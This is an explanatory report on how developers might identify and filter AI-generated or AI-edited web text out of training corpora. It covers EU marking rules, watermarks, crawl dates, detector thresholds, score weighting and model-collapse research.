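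A mark also doesn't prove that a model changed a text substantially. Providers may mark exempt output, as Anthropic does with Claude's translations. To use the exception, a provider would have to tell minor edits from major ones, and Saha and Feizi's polishing experiment showed that the user's request is a poor guide to the difference.

The law also doesn't require providers to record a text's full chain of origin and modifications, according to the Commission's Guidelines. A provider can comply by marking the final text as "AI-generated or manipulated", without showing what the person wrote first.

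### The Code of Practice

Providers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Commission published it in June 2026 and confirmed in July that it was adequate for this purpose. Bontcheva and five other independent experts led the drafting. Providers who sign it commit to marking their output, offering a way to detect the marks, meeting quality standards and testing the results. Four more commitments concern organizations that publish AI content.

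The Code treats text differently depending on its format:

| Text | Signed metadata | Watermark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a file such as a PDF, Word document or HTML page | Required | Required |
| Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, of 200 tokens or more | Not required | Required |
| Free-form text under 200 tokens | Not required | Not required |

The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for news media, says in a post (IPTC, 2026) that C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata, although the Code doesn't name it. The Code exempts free-form text because such text "cannot transport metadata". C2PA can put metadata in text using invisible characters, at least in principle, but the Code doesn't require them.

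This exemption probably covers most of the chatbot text that reaches the web. When a user copies a reply from a chat window into a blog, the blog's software creates the HTML page. The AI provider never handles that page, so it can't sign it. Signatories also promise to preserve metadata on files that users give their AI systems, but that promise doesn't apply to extracting text for a training corpus.

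By February 2, 2027, signatories to the Code have to make it easier to use one another's watermark detectors, which could help corpus builders more than the metadata does. One option is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which company's detector to use. Anyone who found a signpost would know, without having the secret key, that the text had probably come from that company's model. But companies may choose other options, such as a shared detection service, and the Code lets them restrict watermark detection for free-form text to verified experts.

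Detection services may also report what proportion of a text the model changed, and where. This would be useful for edited pages, but services don't have to report it, and they can't estimate it from a watermark with too few marked words.

The Code doesn't accept document-level detectors as a substitute for marks. It calls detection without marks "forensic" and says such methods weren't mature enough in June 2026 to meet the law's requirements.

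*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study written for the Commission, explains why the Code calls for two kinds of mark. It compares methods including watermarks, metadata and providers' logs of their output, and finds that none meets all the legal requirements alone. Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to remove. A robust watermark is hard to remove, but it can remain after someone changes what the text says, so the provider appears to have produced the altered version.

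Using both metadata and watermarks helps, but an attacker can still delete the metadata, change the text and keep the watermark. Puccetti also notes that the law doesn't define an "assistive" purpose, and suggests grammar correction as one possible meaning, which the Commission later adopted in its Guidelines.

Another of Puccetti's proposals would suit corpus builders better than separate detectors. A trusted body would run a single service that first checked a text for signed metadata and, if it found none, sent the text to each participating provider's detector. Puccetti proposed this for ordinary readers checking one text at a time. A developer with more than a billion pages would need a much larger service, which would still find no mark in lightly edited pages.

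According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, providers have until December 2, 2026 to comply with the law for AI systems already on the market before August 2, 2026. They don't have to mark older output, so the law doesn't help identify text from ChatGPT's first three and a half years.

### Dates

A page that a crawler saved before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 can't contain ChatGPT's wording, so a corpus builder can use the crawl date instead of a detector. This evidence is strong because the crawler, not the page's author, recorded the date. It also rules out light ChatGPT edits, which no detector finds reliably.

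A date before ChatGPT's release doesn't prove that a person wrote every word. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-3 since 2020, and machine translation and programs that reword articles to attract search traffic are older. The program Lsjbot generated most of the articles in the Cebuano edition of Wikipedia years before ChatGPT. A date cut-off excludes text written or edited by modern chatbots, which is most of what developers worry about, but it doesn't exclude all automatic text.

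Publication dates are weaker evidence than crawl dates. Most pages have no publication date, and website owners can set any date they like. Some pages also keep their original date after a rewrite, so a page marked "2015" that a crawler first saved in 2025 could have had its grammar corrected by AI in between.

A crawl date gives only the latest time a text could have been written. A crawler may first reach a page from 2009 in 2024, and a strict cut-off on crawl date would discard it. C2PA's guidance calls its time-stamps "proof of existence" at a given time, so they can't show that a text is new either. They also help little with text from before 2022, when C2PA published its first specification.

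If an archive has saved the same page twice, a developer can train on the older copy. Comparing the copies also shows how much the page has changed, which a detector can only estimate from the final version. The comparison doesn't show whether a person or a model made the changes.

A date cut-off discards everything people have written since that date, so its false positive rate on recent text is 100%. If Pew's figure is typical and 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release show signs of AI, a cut-off at the release date discards about 65 pages without such signs for every 35 with them.

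The date cut-off discards all reporting on the 2024 Olympics, every law passed since 2022 and the manuals for all newer software. It also removes recent slang and names, and new senses of old words. A developer can add some of the missing facts from selected sources, such as official records, but those won't show how people now write to each other. The gap grows every year, so a date cut-off suits a fixed reference collection better than a corpus that has to stay current.

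### Disclosures

Some authors disclose that they used AI, and some platforms let them label their posts. These disclosures are usually reliable, since most writers have little reason to invent them. They can also reveal edits that a detector misses, as with the peer reviewer whose AI-smoothed reviews had passed as fully human.

The lack of an AI disclosure is much weaker evidence of a page's origin than a disclosure is. The 2025 study of American newspapers found that they rarely disclosed their use of AI. Suppose AI helped with 30% of the pages in a collection, and one in twenty of those pages has a disclosure. Removing the pages with disclosures would lower the AI-assisted share only from 30% to about 29%.

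Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text that informs the public on matters of public interest to disclose it. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper article that a reporter wrote, a chatbot polished and an editor checked would normally need no label. Faegre Drinker warns that a merely routine review isn't enough, but a reader or a crawler can't detect how carefully an editor worked.

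Even a clear label may not reach the corpus. The Code of Practice lets publishers use a standard icon with the letters "AI", but a text extraction program may remove it along with the page's other images. Labels, like manifests, are easiest to find in the original page.

Authors who disclose AI use also seldom say how much editing it did. "Written with the help of AI" could mean a spelling check or a complete draft. A developer who removed every page with such a disclosure would lose lightly edited pages by candid authors and keep heavily edited pages by authors who said nothing. Few pages would be lost, but they would be the best documented. A developer studying edited text has more reason to keep these pages, since their authors have identified them as edited.

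### Revision histories

Wikipedia keeps nearly every saved version of an article, along with the time of the save and the account that made it. A developer can compare any two versions and list the changes.

A developer can also use the edit history to date each sentence separately. Suppose an article has 40 sentences, and 30 of them appeared unchanged in its October 2022 version. Chatbots released later cannot have written or polished those 30. The developer could keep the whole October 2022 version, or keep the current article and mark the ten newer sentences as uncertain. Knowing where the changes are gives blended text some of the advantages of segmented text.

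An edit history doesn't show how an editor produced a change. If an editor copies a paragraph into a chatbot, asks for better grammar and saves the result, the log contains an ordinary edit from a human account. The editor may add a note such as "fixed grammar", but that is accurate whether or not they used AI. Detectors can't reliably identify such edits either, since those tested on neutral rewrites of Wikipedia sentences did little better than guessing.

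An edit history can also begin after a model has already been used. If someone drafts an article with a chatbot and pastes it into Wikipedia, the first saved version already contains the model's wording. A long series of small edits looks more like human work, but an automated account could produce one too.

Returning to an old version loses any improvements editors have made since October 2022, such as correcting a wrong date, removing an invented quotation or adding an election result. Keeping only the 30 old sentences from the example could be worse than using either complete version, because a paragraph might then name a mayor's successor without saying that the mayor had left office.

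Edit histories are rare outside wikis and public software projects. Blogs, shops and news sites generally publish only the current text, so a corpus limited to sources with full histories would contain plenty of encyclopedia articles and technical documentation but few reviews, personal stories or local news reports.

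## Turning detector scores into a filtering rule

A developer who has scored every document still has to choose a rule for what to do with the scores. Take a corpus of 1,000 documents: 600 wholly human, 300 lightly edited and 100 AI-generated. Suppose that the detector flags 7% of the human documents and 41% of the edited ones, which were GLTR's rates before and after GPT-4o's lightest polish, and that it catches 90% of the generated ones, which is an assumption. If the developer drops every flagged document, the result is:

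| Documents | In the corpus | Dropped | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 600 | 42 | 558 |
| Lightly edited | 300 | 123 | 177 |
| AI-generated | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 255 | 745 |

Only 90 of the 255 dropped documents (35%) are AI-generated. The filter reduces edited text from 30% of the corpus to 24%. If the developer wants to remove only generated text, the filter wrongly drops 165 documents. If the developer wants to remove all text that AI generated or edited, it wrongly drops only 42 but leaves 187 such documents, which make up a quarter of the filtered corpus.

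### Moving the threshold

The next table keeps the same corpus and adds invented flag rates for a higher and a lower threshold:

| Threshold | Human, edited and generated flagged | Documents dropped | Generated documents left | Edited share of what remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher | 1%, 15%, 70% | 121 | 30 | 29% |
| Original | 7%, 41%, 90% | 255 | 10 | 24% |
| Lower | 20%, 70%, 98% | 428 | 2 | 16% |

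The lower threshold removes 173 more documents than the original one, of which only 8 are AI-generated, 87 are edited, and 78 are wholly human. That is a very bad trade for a developer who only wants to remove generated text. It is a better one for a developer who also wants to remove edited text, though 90 edited documents still get through.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) cites results for Binoculars on the RAID benchmark, where lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% raised the share of AI text it missed from 20% to 27%. In the 1,000-document corpus, the same change would keep 24 more human documents and let in seven more generated ones. These figures don't cover the 300 lightly edited documents, for which the threshold matters most.

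### Weighting documents by score

A threshold treats a document that scores just below it the same as one that scores zero. A developer can instead use the score as a weight, so that the model trains more often on documents that look human-written. Drayson and colleagues tested this on model collapse.

They first trained three small classifiers on MAGE, a collection of human texts and texts by 27 language models. The best one builds on ModernBERT, a 150-million-parameter encoder. Its AUROC was 0.986 on MAGE's ordinary test set and 0.943 on a set with four unfamiliar kinds of text and an unfamiliar generator, GPT-4. Its accuracy fell more, from 94.8% to 86.1%. The RoBERTa version did almost as well on the ordinary test set, but its AUROC dropped to 0.846 on the unfamiliar texts.

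If q is the detector's score for a document, from 0 for human to 1 for machine, the document's weight is proportional to

(1 − q)^b

The exponent b corrects for the detector's habit of giving high scores, which it acquired because 71% of its training texts were machine-written. Its best threshold was 0.8674, not 0.5. Drayson and colleagues set b to 1 + t/(1 − t), where t is that threshold, and this works out to about 7.5. Such a large exponent makes the weights fall very steeply:

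| Score | How often the document is picked, relative to one with a score of 0.1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 84 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 84,000 |

A simple filter would keep a document that scores 0.8, because that is below the detector's threshold, but this weighting rule almost never selects it. In practice, the rule is close to a filter with a much lower threshold.

The exponent matters for edited text, which often gets middling scores. Suppose that every human document in the 1,000-document corpus scores 0.1, every edited one 0.4 and every generated one 0.9. Edited text would then make up about 25% of the documents picked with an exponent of 1, but about 2% with an exponent of 7.5. At the higher exponent, a developer who chose weighting as a milder alternative to dropping edited pages would still lose nearly all of them.

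### What weighting did to GPT-2 and SmolLM2

Drayson and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia experiment over ten generations of models, this time adding human text to each training pool. The procedure had no information about which documents were human. They used the weights to sample a new training set 1.5 times as large as the pool. They sampled with replacement, using each document at most ten times.

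The table gives results for one of the three tested mixes of human and machine text, the one with equal parts human text, output from the latest model and output from older models. "All data" means training on the whole pool without selection. The diversity score falls when a text repeats phrases, and the human Wikipedia text scored 88.8.

| Model and how it picked words | Perplexity, first generation | Perplexity, tenth generation, all data | Same, weighted | Diversity, tenth generation, all data | Same, weighted |
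| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, from the 50 likeliest tokens | 29.2 | 31.3 | 29.5 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| GPT-2, plain random sampling | 29.3 | 31.8 | 29.7 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| SmolLM2, from the 50 likeliest tokens | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 76.2 | 81.9 |
| SmolLM2, favoring likelier tokens | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 71.2 | 79.6 |

Weighting removed between 56% and 90% of the rise in perplexity, and it moved diversity closer to the human level in every row. (GPT-2's plain random sampling produced too much variety, because its text was drifting into incoherence.)

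Across all three mixes, weighting produced a final perplexity 1.5% to 25.7% lower than training on everything did. The 25.7% figure warrants caution because it is far above the next largest, 7.4%, and comes from the mix with the most human text, where collapse should have been mildest.

### How weighting could beat a perfect filter

Drayson and colleagues also trained models on only the human documents in each pool, as if a perfect detector had removed the rest. When the pool was half human and half machine text, weighting gave better results than this perfect filter. They take this as a sign that well-chosen machine text is useful training data. That is plausible, since weighting is most likely to keep the machine documents that most resemble human writing.

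But the weighted models also trained on more documents. For a pool with 1,000 human and 1,000 machine documents, the perfect filter leaves 1,000, while weighting draws 3,000, or 1.5 times the whole pool. If most of those are human, the model trains on each human document almost three times instead of once. More passes over a small dataset often improve a model, so the extra passes alone could explain the advantage.

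The 50% upsampling accounts for only part of that difference. Without it, weighting would still draw 2,000 documents, twice as many as the perfect filter. A fair test would train the perfect filter's model on its 1,000 documents three times, but Drayson and colleagues don't report one. Their other mixes give a slight reason to doubt that extra passes explain the whole advantage. With half as much human text as AI text, weighting draws 4.5 times as many documents as the perfect filter leaves, yet they claim an advantage only for the equal mix. This may be because repeating a smaller set of documents helps less.

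The comparison with training on all the data has the same problem to a lesser degree, because weighting drew 50% more documents. The models were also small (117 million and 360 million parameters) and had already learned general English before the experiment.

The experiment's biggest gap for edited text is that its pool contained no AI-edited human documents. The machine documents were segmented mixed text, half human text and half a model's continuation. The experiment supports weighting as a defense against a model's own continuations, but it does not show how weighting would affect a human page whose grammar a chatbot had fixed.

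### Keeping every page with a label

Labeling each document with its detector score lets every training run set its own threshold, and the scores need little storage. Four-byte scores for the 1.59 billion usable pages in an average Common Crawl scan would take up about 6 gigabytes.

A score is useful later only if the developer also records the detector, its version and the scoring date. For example, a score of 0.5 from a two-class version of Pangram means something different from a 0.5 from an EditLens version. The developer should also keep the extracted text so that a better detector can rescore it.

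A developer could also put the detector's label in the training data, by marking the start of each document "probably human" or "probably AI". The model would learn to associate each marker with a style, and the developer could then ask for the human style when using the model. But the model would also learn the detector's mistakes. In the 1,000-document corpus, the "probably AI" marker would be on 42 human documents, and the "probably human" marker would be on 177 edited ones.

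### Judging whole websites

A single page gives a detector little evidence, but a website may have hundreds of pages. He and Govindan combine scores from several pages to find sites whose text is mostly AI-generated. They score 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and calculate the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile of the scores. A simple classifier then labels the site from these nine values.

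For testing, they took 10,000 sites that Common Crawl had saved in 2014. They also made AI-generated versions of 1,172 sites by replacing the main text of every sampled page. These are the error rates, each of which 90% of their 30 trials stayed at or below:

| Pages per site | Human sites flagged | Generated sites missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70% | 15.2% |
| 15 | 0.12% | 1.5% |

Cleaning the pages mattered about as much as adding more of them. Without the steps that removed short pages, badly formed text and text repeated across a site, the error rates with 15 pages were 1.7% and 13.7%. Adding pages cannot remove every error, because pages on one site share the same peculiarities. One of the human sites that the method flagged hosts the Bible, and language models can easily predict the text on every page of it.

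He and Govindan also had models polish every sampled page of 328 human sites. The method labeled only one to three of these sites as AI-generated in each trial, even though the prompt asked for a rewrite and so probably produced heavier changes than light editing. A filter using this rule would therefore keep almost all of the polished sites, which suits a developer only if they want to keep edited pages.

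The method now works poorly on text from newer models. In September 2026, He and Govindan made 67 new sites with the website builder Wix, and their detector missed all of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3, although there were only seven sites per model. The 90% catch rate in the 1,000-document example is therefore too high for Binoculars on text from these models. Replacing Binoculars with the commercial Pangram detector solved the problem in a small test, but He and Govindan estimate that scoring 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000 with Pangram, compared with about $300 with Binoculars.

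Many sites are also too small to judge this way. Only about a third of the recent sites with any usable pages had the required 15. The rule works worst on the least-linked sites, where AI text is most common. Visokay and colleagues found only 9 to 28 pages on the typical site in their two least-linked tiers.

Dropping those two tiers altogether, without running a detector, would remove the source of about 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021, but it would also discard 70.5% of all usable pages. Even in the lowest tier, nearly three-quarters of pages show no AI involvement.

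A single label for a site can also be out of date for some of its pages. He and Govindan compared older and newer pages on 34,172 sites that had at least four of each. On 14% of the sites, pages dated after ChatGPT's release scored clearly more like AI text than earlier pages. When they shuffled the dates, only about 1% of sites showed such a shift. For sites that changed in this way, a developer would do better to judge each period separately and keep the old pages.

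### Selecting surprising text

A developer who filters to prevent model collapse may not need to know who wrote a document. *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024) selects documents by how much they surprise the model being trained, an approach known as surplexity filtering. The measure is ordinary perplexity, but the model that computes it changes after every round.

Their main experiment used Llama 2 7B and 15,000 human-written documents from Wikipedia, BBC news and abstracts of language research. In each of ten rounds, the model continued 1,000 openings from human-written documents, and its outputs were added to the pool. The filter then picked the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity, whatever their origin, and the model was trained on those.

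When Gambetta and colleagues trained the model only on its own continuations, a measure of word variety fell by 7.5% over the ten rounds, and accuracy at choosing the sensible ending for a short passage fell by 23% relative to the start. With the perplexity filter, word variety stayed about the same as in a model trained only on human documents, and accuracy was slightly higher. Three other models gave similar results.

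Nearly all the documents the filter picked were human, even though it had no information about their origin. This was easy because the pool started with 15,000 human documents and gained only 1,000 machine documents a round, so about 60% of it was still human at the end. On a corpus with little human text, the filter would have fewer human documents to choose from.

It also left out a lot of good human writing, including Wikipedia articles that few corpus builders would want to discard. Fewer than 100 of the 1,000 documents picked in each round came from Wikipedia, because encyclopedia articles were almost as predictable to Llama 2 as its own output. A passage about the First Amendment had a perplexity of 1.6, while a research abstract had 44.5.

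Light editing would probably lower a page's rank too, since correcting a typo replaces a surprising token with a predictable one. An unedited draft would therefore rank above its proofread version, and spam or garbled text might rank above both. Gambetta and colleagues suggest an upper limit on perplexity to exclude random text. They also acknowledge the added computation, because the current model must rescore the whole pool before every round.

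In a separate test, they sorted 10,000 human and 10,000 AI-generated documents by perplexity and trained a model on each tenth. Low-perplexity documents caused more collapse in both groups, but AI-generated ones did more damage than human ones. Predictability therefore explains part of the harm, but origin also matters.

### Measuring repetition without a model

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, published in October, proposes a filter that needs no language model. (He isn't the Mitchell of DetectGPT.) It estimates a text's entropy rate, which is roughly how much new information each word adds, from how often the text repeats itself. For a text of n words,

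H = n · log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ)

where Λᵢ is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word i that hasn't already appeared. In "the ferry was late the ferry was full", each of the first four words is new, so their lengths are 1. At the second "the", the phrase has to run to "the ferry was full" before it is new, so the length is 4. The remaining three lengths are 3, 2 and 1. The lengths add up to 14, and H is 8 × 3 / 14, or about 1.7 bits per word. Eight different words would give 3 bits.

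Mitchell tested the filter on Llama 3.1 8B over six generations, without any human text. Each generation wrote 80 long documents, and he trained the next one on 40 of them. He compared three ways of choosing the 40, and the table gives the change from random choice in the last generation's text:

| Measure | Highest entropy rate | Highest model uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different three-word phrases | +42% | +7% |
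| Vocabulary | +30% | +4% |
| Repeated four-word phrases | −19% | −3% |

The changes in the right-hand column could be due to chance. Model uncertainty is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is similar but not identical to the perplexity that Gambetta and colleagues used. After one round of training, uncertainty barely differed between documents, so choosing by it was little better than choosing at random. Mitchell also computed the earlier method's measure and found that its range narrowed in the same way.

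The two papers' findings may be compatible. Gambetta and colleagues included human documents in every pool, and perplexity could separate those from the machine text. Mitchell's pools contained only machine text, so there was little for perplexity to separate.

The entropy-rate filter preserved variety but did not prevent a loss of ability. Accuracy on HellaSwag, the same test of sensible endings, fell from 72.9% to about 65% with all three of Mitchell's methods for choosing documents. The three methods made no difference on two other tests, of general knowledge and school mathematics.

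The filter takes under 10 milliseconds per document. But Mitchell computes the score on the first 1,500 words and discards shorter texts, because their scores are too high. That would exclude most ordinary web pages. He also warns that the filter can't rank documents that a model has repeatedly rephrased, since rephrasing makes their surface patterns alike. Such rephrasing is the closest his experiments come to AI editing. A page with a few corrected commas would get almost the same score as before, so the filter would neither detect light editing nor penalize it.

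### Combining several signals

A developer who has a detector score, a watermark test result and a crawl date for the same page can combine them with Bayes' rule. Each signal has a likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal occurs in AI-edited documents divided by how often it occurs in other documents. Multiplying the starting odds that the page is AI-edited by each signal's ratio gives the new odds.

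In the 1,000-document corpus, suppose that a watermark test finds a mark in 20% of generated documents, 2% of edited ones and 1% of human ones. For a page that the detector has flagged and that also has a mark, the odds are:

| Comparison | Starting odds | Detector flag | Watermark found | New odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated against human | 1 to 6 | × 12.9 | × 20 | 43 to 1 |
| Generated against edited | 1 to 3 | × 2.2 | × 10 | 7.3 to 1 |

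Together these odds give an 86% chance that the page is AI-generated, compared with 35% from the detector's flag alone. If the test finds no mark, the chance falls only to 31%. In the table, a flag multiplies the odds that a page is generated rather than edited by just 2.2, so it does little to separate the two.

The developer can then weigh the two possible mistakes. If losing a page worth keeping is twice as bad as keeping a generated one, dropping a page makes sense only when the chance it is generated exceeds two-thirds. A flag would meet that threshold only when combined with a watermark.

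Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent within each group. For example, the watermark test must be no more likely to err on human pages that the detector misjudged than on other human pages. Two detectors of the same kind usually fail this condition. If the developer added a second detector that flagged exactly the same documents as the first, multiplying its ratios as well would raise the calculated chance that a flagged page is AI-generated from 35% to 60%, even though the second detector added no information.

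Real detectors overlap less than that, but enough to matter. Visokay and colleagues decided against using the commercial Pangram 4 as an independent check because its errors were too closely tied to those of open Pangram. He and Govindan measured what a second detector added to Binoculars when judging whole sites:

| Detectors | Human sites flagged | Generated sites missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 0.12% | 1.5% |
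| Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT | 0.30% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars and L2D | 0.04% | 0.68% |
| All 15 detectors tested | 0.06% | 0.68% |

Fast-DetectGPT measures nearly the same thing as Binoculars, and adding it didn't help. L2D uses a different method, in which a model rewrites the text, and adding it cut both kinds of error by more than half. L2D takes about six times as much compute as Binoculars. Adding the other 13 detectors to these two brought no further improvement.

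When detectors tend to flag the same documents, a developer can combine their results by running them all on labeled documents and counting how often each combination of results occurs among AI-edited and unedited documents. With two detectors, the likelihood ratio for "both flagged" is the share of AI-edited documents that both flag divided by the share of unedited documents that both flag. This method doesn't assume that the detectors are independent. The labeled set has to include lightly edited documents, or the ratios won't apply to them.

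### What published filters check

Ordinary filtering is far from any of these rules. Dolma's quality filter drops lines without final punctuation and rejects texts with heavy repetition, few common English words or too many bullet points. A fluent AI-generated article easily passes this filter. He and Govindan applied it, along with other cleaning steps, to sites that Common Crawl saved between January and July 2026. Of the sites that had 15 pages left, they classified 20.9% as mostly AI-generated.

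*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that website owners use to trap crawlers in mazes of automatically generated junk. One such page got into FineWeb, a large public corpus built from Common Crawl. A simple word-chaining program had assembled its sentences, but FineWeb's language filter rated the page as English with a confidence of 0.985. When the researchers rebuilt FineWeb's filtering steps, only 3% of the archived maze pages got through, but these show that a page can pass every surface-level check without making sense. The paper recommends that developers check whether content is correct or where it came from.

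## Whether lightly edited text harms the models trained on it

A filter that removes AI-edited pages also removes the human writing in them, so a developer needs to know what the trained model gains in return. That depends partly on what the editing changed. Here are three edits of an invented restaurant review:

| What the edit changed | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | The soup were cold and honestly I wont go back. |
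| Surface form | The soup was cold and honestly I won't go back. |
| Style | Unfortunately, the soup was cold, and I will not be returning. |
| Opinion | The soup was a little cold, but I look forward to another visit. |

Correcting spelling and grammar in a customer review removes little that is useful to a developer, although a model that has to handle misspelled messages needs some in its training data. Changing the style keeps the complaint but may word it like thousands of other reviews. Changing the opinion makes the review a false record of what the customer thought.

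Most research on training with machine text doesn't separate these changes, because it studies text that models generated.

### How a small share of synthetic text can limit a model

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, give the strongest theoretical argument for removing machine text. They study a linear model that learns to predict one number from d input numbers. Some training examples are real and follow the correct rule. The others are synthetic and follow a slightly different rule. With n examples in total, and n much larger than d, the error on real test data is about

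σ²d/n + p²c²

where σ² is the random noise in the examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² is the average squared difference between the answers that the two rules give. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The table applies the formula with d = 100, σ² = 1 and c² = 1:

| Training examples | Error, no synthetic data | Error, 1% synthetic | Error, 10% synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
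| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 0.010001 |

When 1% of the training data is synthetic, the second hundredfold increase in examples only halves the error. Dohmatob and colleagues call this "strong model collapse". If the developer can tell synthetic data from real data and gives it less weight, the best weight for the synthetic data approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

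The paper says that as little as 1% synthetic data can have this effect. *Context Collapse* (2026) attributes a figure of 0.1% to the same work. The formula has no threshold at these or any other values. Its limit on the error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so at 1% the limit is a ten-thousandth of what it would be with only synthetic data, and a developer with a modest corpus might never notice it.

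The evidence from language models is weaker than the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 on mixtures of short stories and another GPT-2 model's imitations of them. With moderate amounts of imitation, the model improved more slowly as data was added, and the researchers expect that the improvement would eventually stop. The "real" stories were also machine-written, by the model Mixtral.

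In this theory, "synthetic" means any data that follows a different rule from the test data, so it can include edited text. The limit depends on the share of synthetic data (p) times its distance from the test data (c). If light editing moves text a tenth as far from human writing as full generation does, a corpus with 30% lightly edited text would have the same limit as one with 3% generated text.

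Removing the edited pages also leaves less data. By the same formula, removing a share p lowers the error only if

p(1 − p)c² > σ²d/n

With the values in the table and a synthetic share of 30%, removing generated text helps above about 500 examples. For edited text that is a tenth as far from human writing, the threshold is about 48,000. Web corpora are far larger, but language models are also far more complex than this toy model, a rule with 100 inputs, so a developer can't use the formula to determine whether a real corpus is above the threshold.

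The value of c also depends on what the developer wants the model to write. A corrected page is a slightly worse example than the original draft if the model is meant to predict ordinary people's unedited writing, but it may be a better one if the model is meant to write correct English.

### Keeping the human originals

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that earlier experiments were too pessimistic because each generation of synthetic data replaced all the previous data, whereas new text on the web is added to the old. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories, then had each model write a new collection of the same size. The next model predicted the original kind of story less well when the new stories replaced the old ones, but equally well or better when the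 researchers kept the old stories and added the new ones.

Having more data didn't explain the difference. In a control experiment, the replacement set grew to the same size as the accumulated one but left out the original stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly. As in the GPT-2 test, the "real" stories came from language models, here GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove a limit for linear models. Each round adds T examples, and training once on the T human examples gives an error of

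V = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

The table gives the error in later rounds as a multiple of V:

| Round | Synthetic data replaces the old | Synthetic data joins the old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| Many | Grows without limit | Approaches 1.64 |

With accumulation, the data from round i makes up 1/i of the collection when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these contributions, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

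The two papers mean different things by collapse, so this result doesn't contradict Dohmatob and colleagues. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean that error grows without limit, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues mean that more data no longer reduces it. After ten rounds of accumulation, the linear model has ten times as many examples as at the start and 55% more error. Ten times as many human examples would have cut the error to about a tenth. In both theories, synthetic data is a poor substitute for new human data, even when it isn't disastrous.

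Accumulating data protects a model only if the developer keeps the original human text. Old crawls still contain human pages from before ChatGPT. But a writer who has a chatbot polish a new draft usually publishes only the polished version, so the draft never reaches the corpus. Edited text therefore replaces some new human writing instead of adding to it.

### Editing human text one token at a time

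Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, come closer to the question by training on human text that a model has edited. Their method, ToEdit, works in three steps:

1. Llama-3-8B reads a human text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it.
2. The program keeps every token with a probability below 0.99.
3. It redraws each of the others from the model's eight likeliest tokens at that position.

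If the program draws according to the model's probabilities, it picks the original token again at least 99% of the time. In one dataset, 12.5% of tokens were eligible for replacement, so at most about one token in 800 would change. The paper's worked example changes much more than that and also shortens a phrase, which replacing tokens one for one can't do, so it is unclear how closely the example reflects the method.

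Zhu and colleagues analyze repeated editing with the same kind of linear model. X holds the inputs of T examples, w\* is the correct rule, and Eᵢ is the noise added in round i. Mᵢ is a matrix that marks which examples the program edits in that round. Their first theorem gives the rule learned after n rounds of editing as

ŵₙ₊₁ = w\* + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(E₁ + M₁E₂ + … + MₙEₙ₊₁)

In words, the learned rule differs from the correct one because of the noise in the original data and the new noise in the edited examples. Their second theorem states that, however many rounds there are,

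test error ≤ 2σ²d/(T − d − 1)

The error is at most twice V, the error from training once on the human data. The theorem assumes a linear rule, independent inputs with equal variance, and at least d + 2 examples. The proof also assumes that no example is edited twice, so editing adds noise to each example at most once. If the program could edit every example in every round, the error would grow without limit, as in the replacement case.

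The proof also has a gap. Editing an example replaces its old noise with the model's prediction, which contains a blend of the noise from all the examples, but the proof treats the old noise and the blend as interchangeable. If two examples both have input 1 and have noises a and b, and the program edits only the first, the old noise shifts the next estimate by a/4 + 3b/4, but the theorem gives a/2 + b/2. A finite limit still seems likely if the program edits each example at most once, but the factor of 2 needs a corrected proof.

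Zhu and colleagues also trained language models on original and edited text. The scores are averages over several tests:

| Training data | Model | Original text | Edited text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General text, training from scratch | OLMo-1B | 32.75 | 33.11 |
| Biomedicine, further training | OLMo-1B | 38.83 | 40.89 |
| Finance, further training | OLMo-1B | 47.92 | 50.21 |
| Biomedicine, further training | Llama-3-8B | 56.04 | 56.48 |
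| Finance, further training | Llama-3-8B | 71.40 | 72.24 |

The edited text did no visible harm. It is less clear that it helped, because most of the gains are small. In a separate biomedical comparison, apparently with OLMo-1B, the model trained on text edited at the same threshold averaged 38.69, slightly below the 38.83 for unedited text.

That comparison also included a test that redrew the least predictable tokens, those with a probability of 0.1 or less, and the average fell to 35.72. This test may be more relevant to writing assistants, which often replace typos and unusual words. But about a third of the tokens were in that range, and the program chose each replacement without using the words that followed, so it probably damaged the text far more than a competent editor would.

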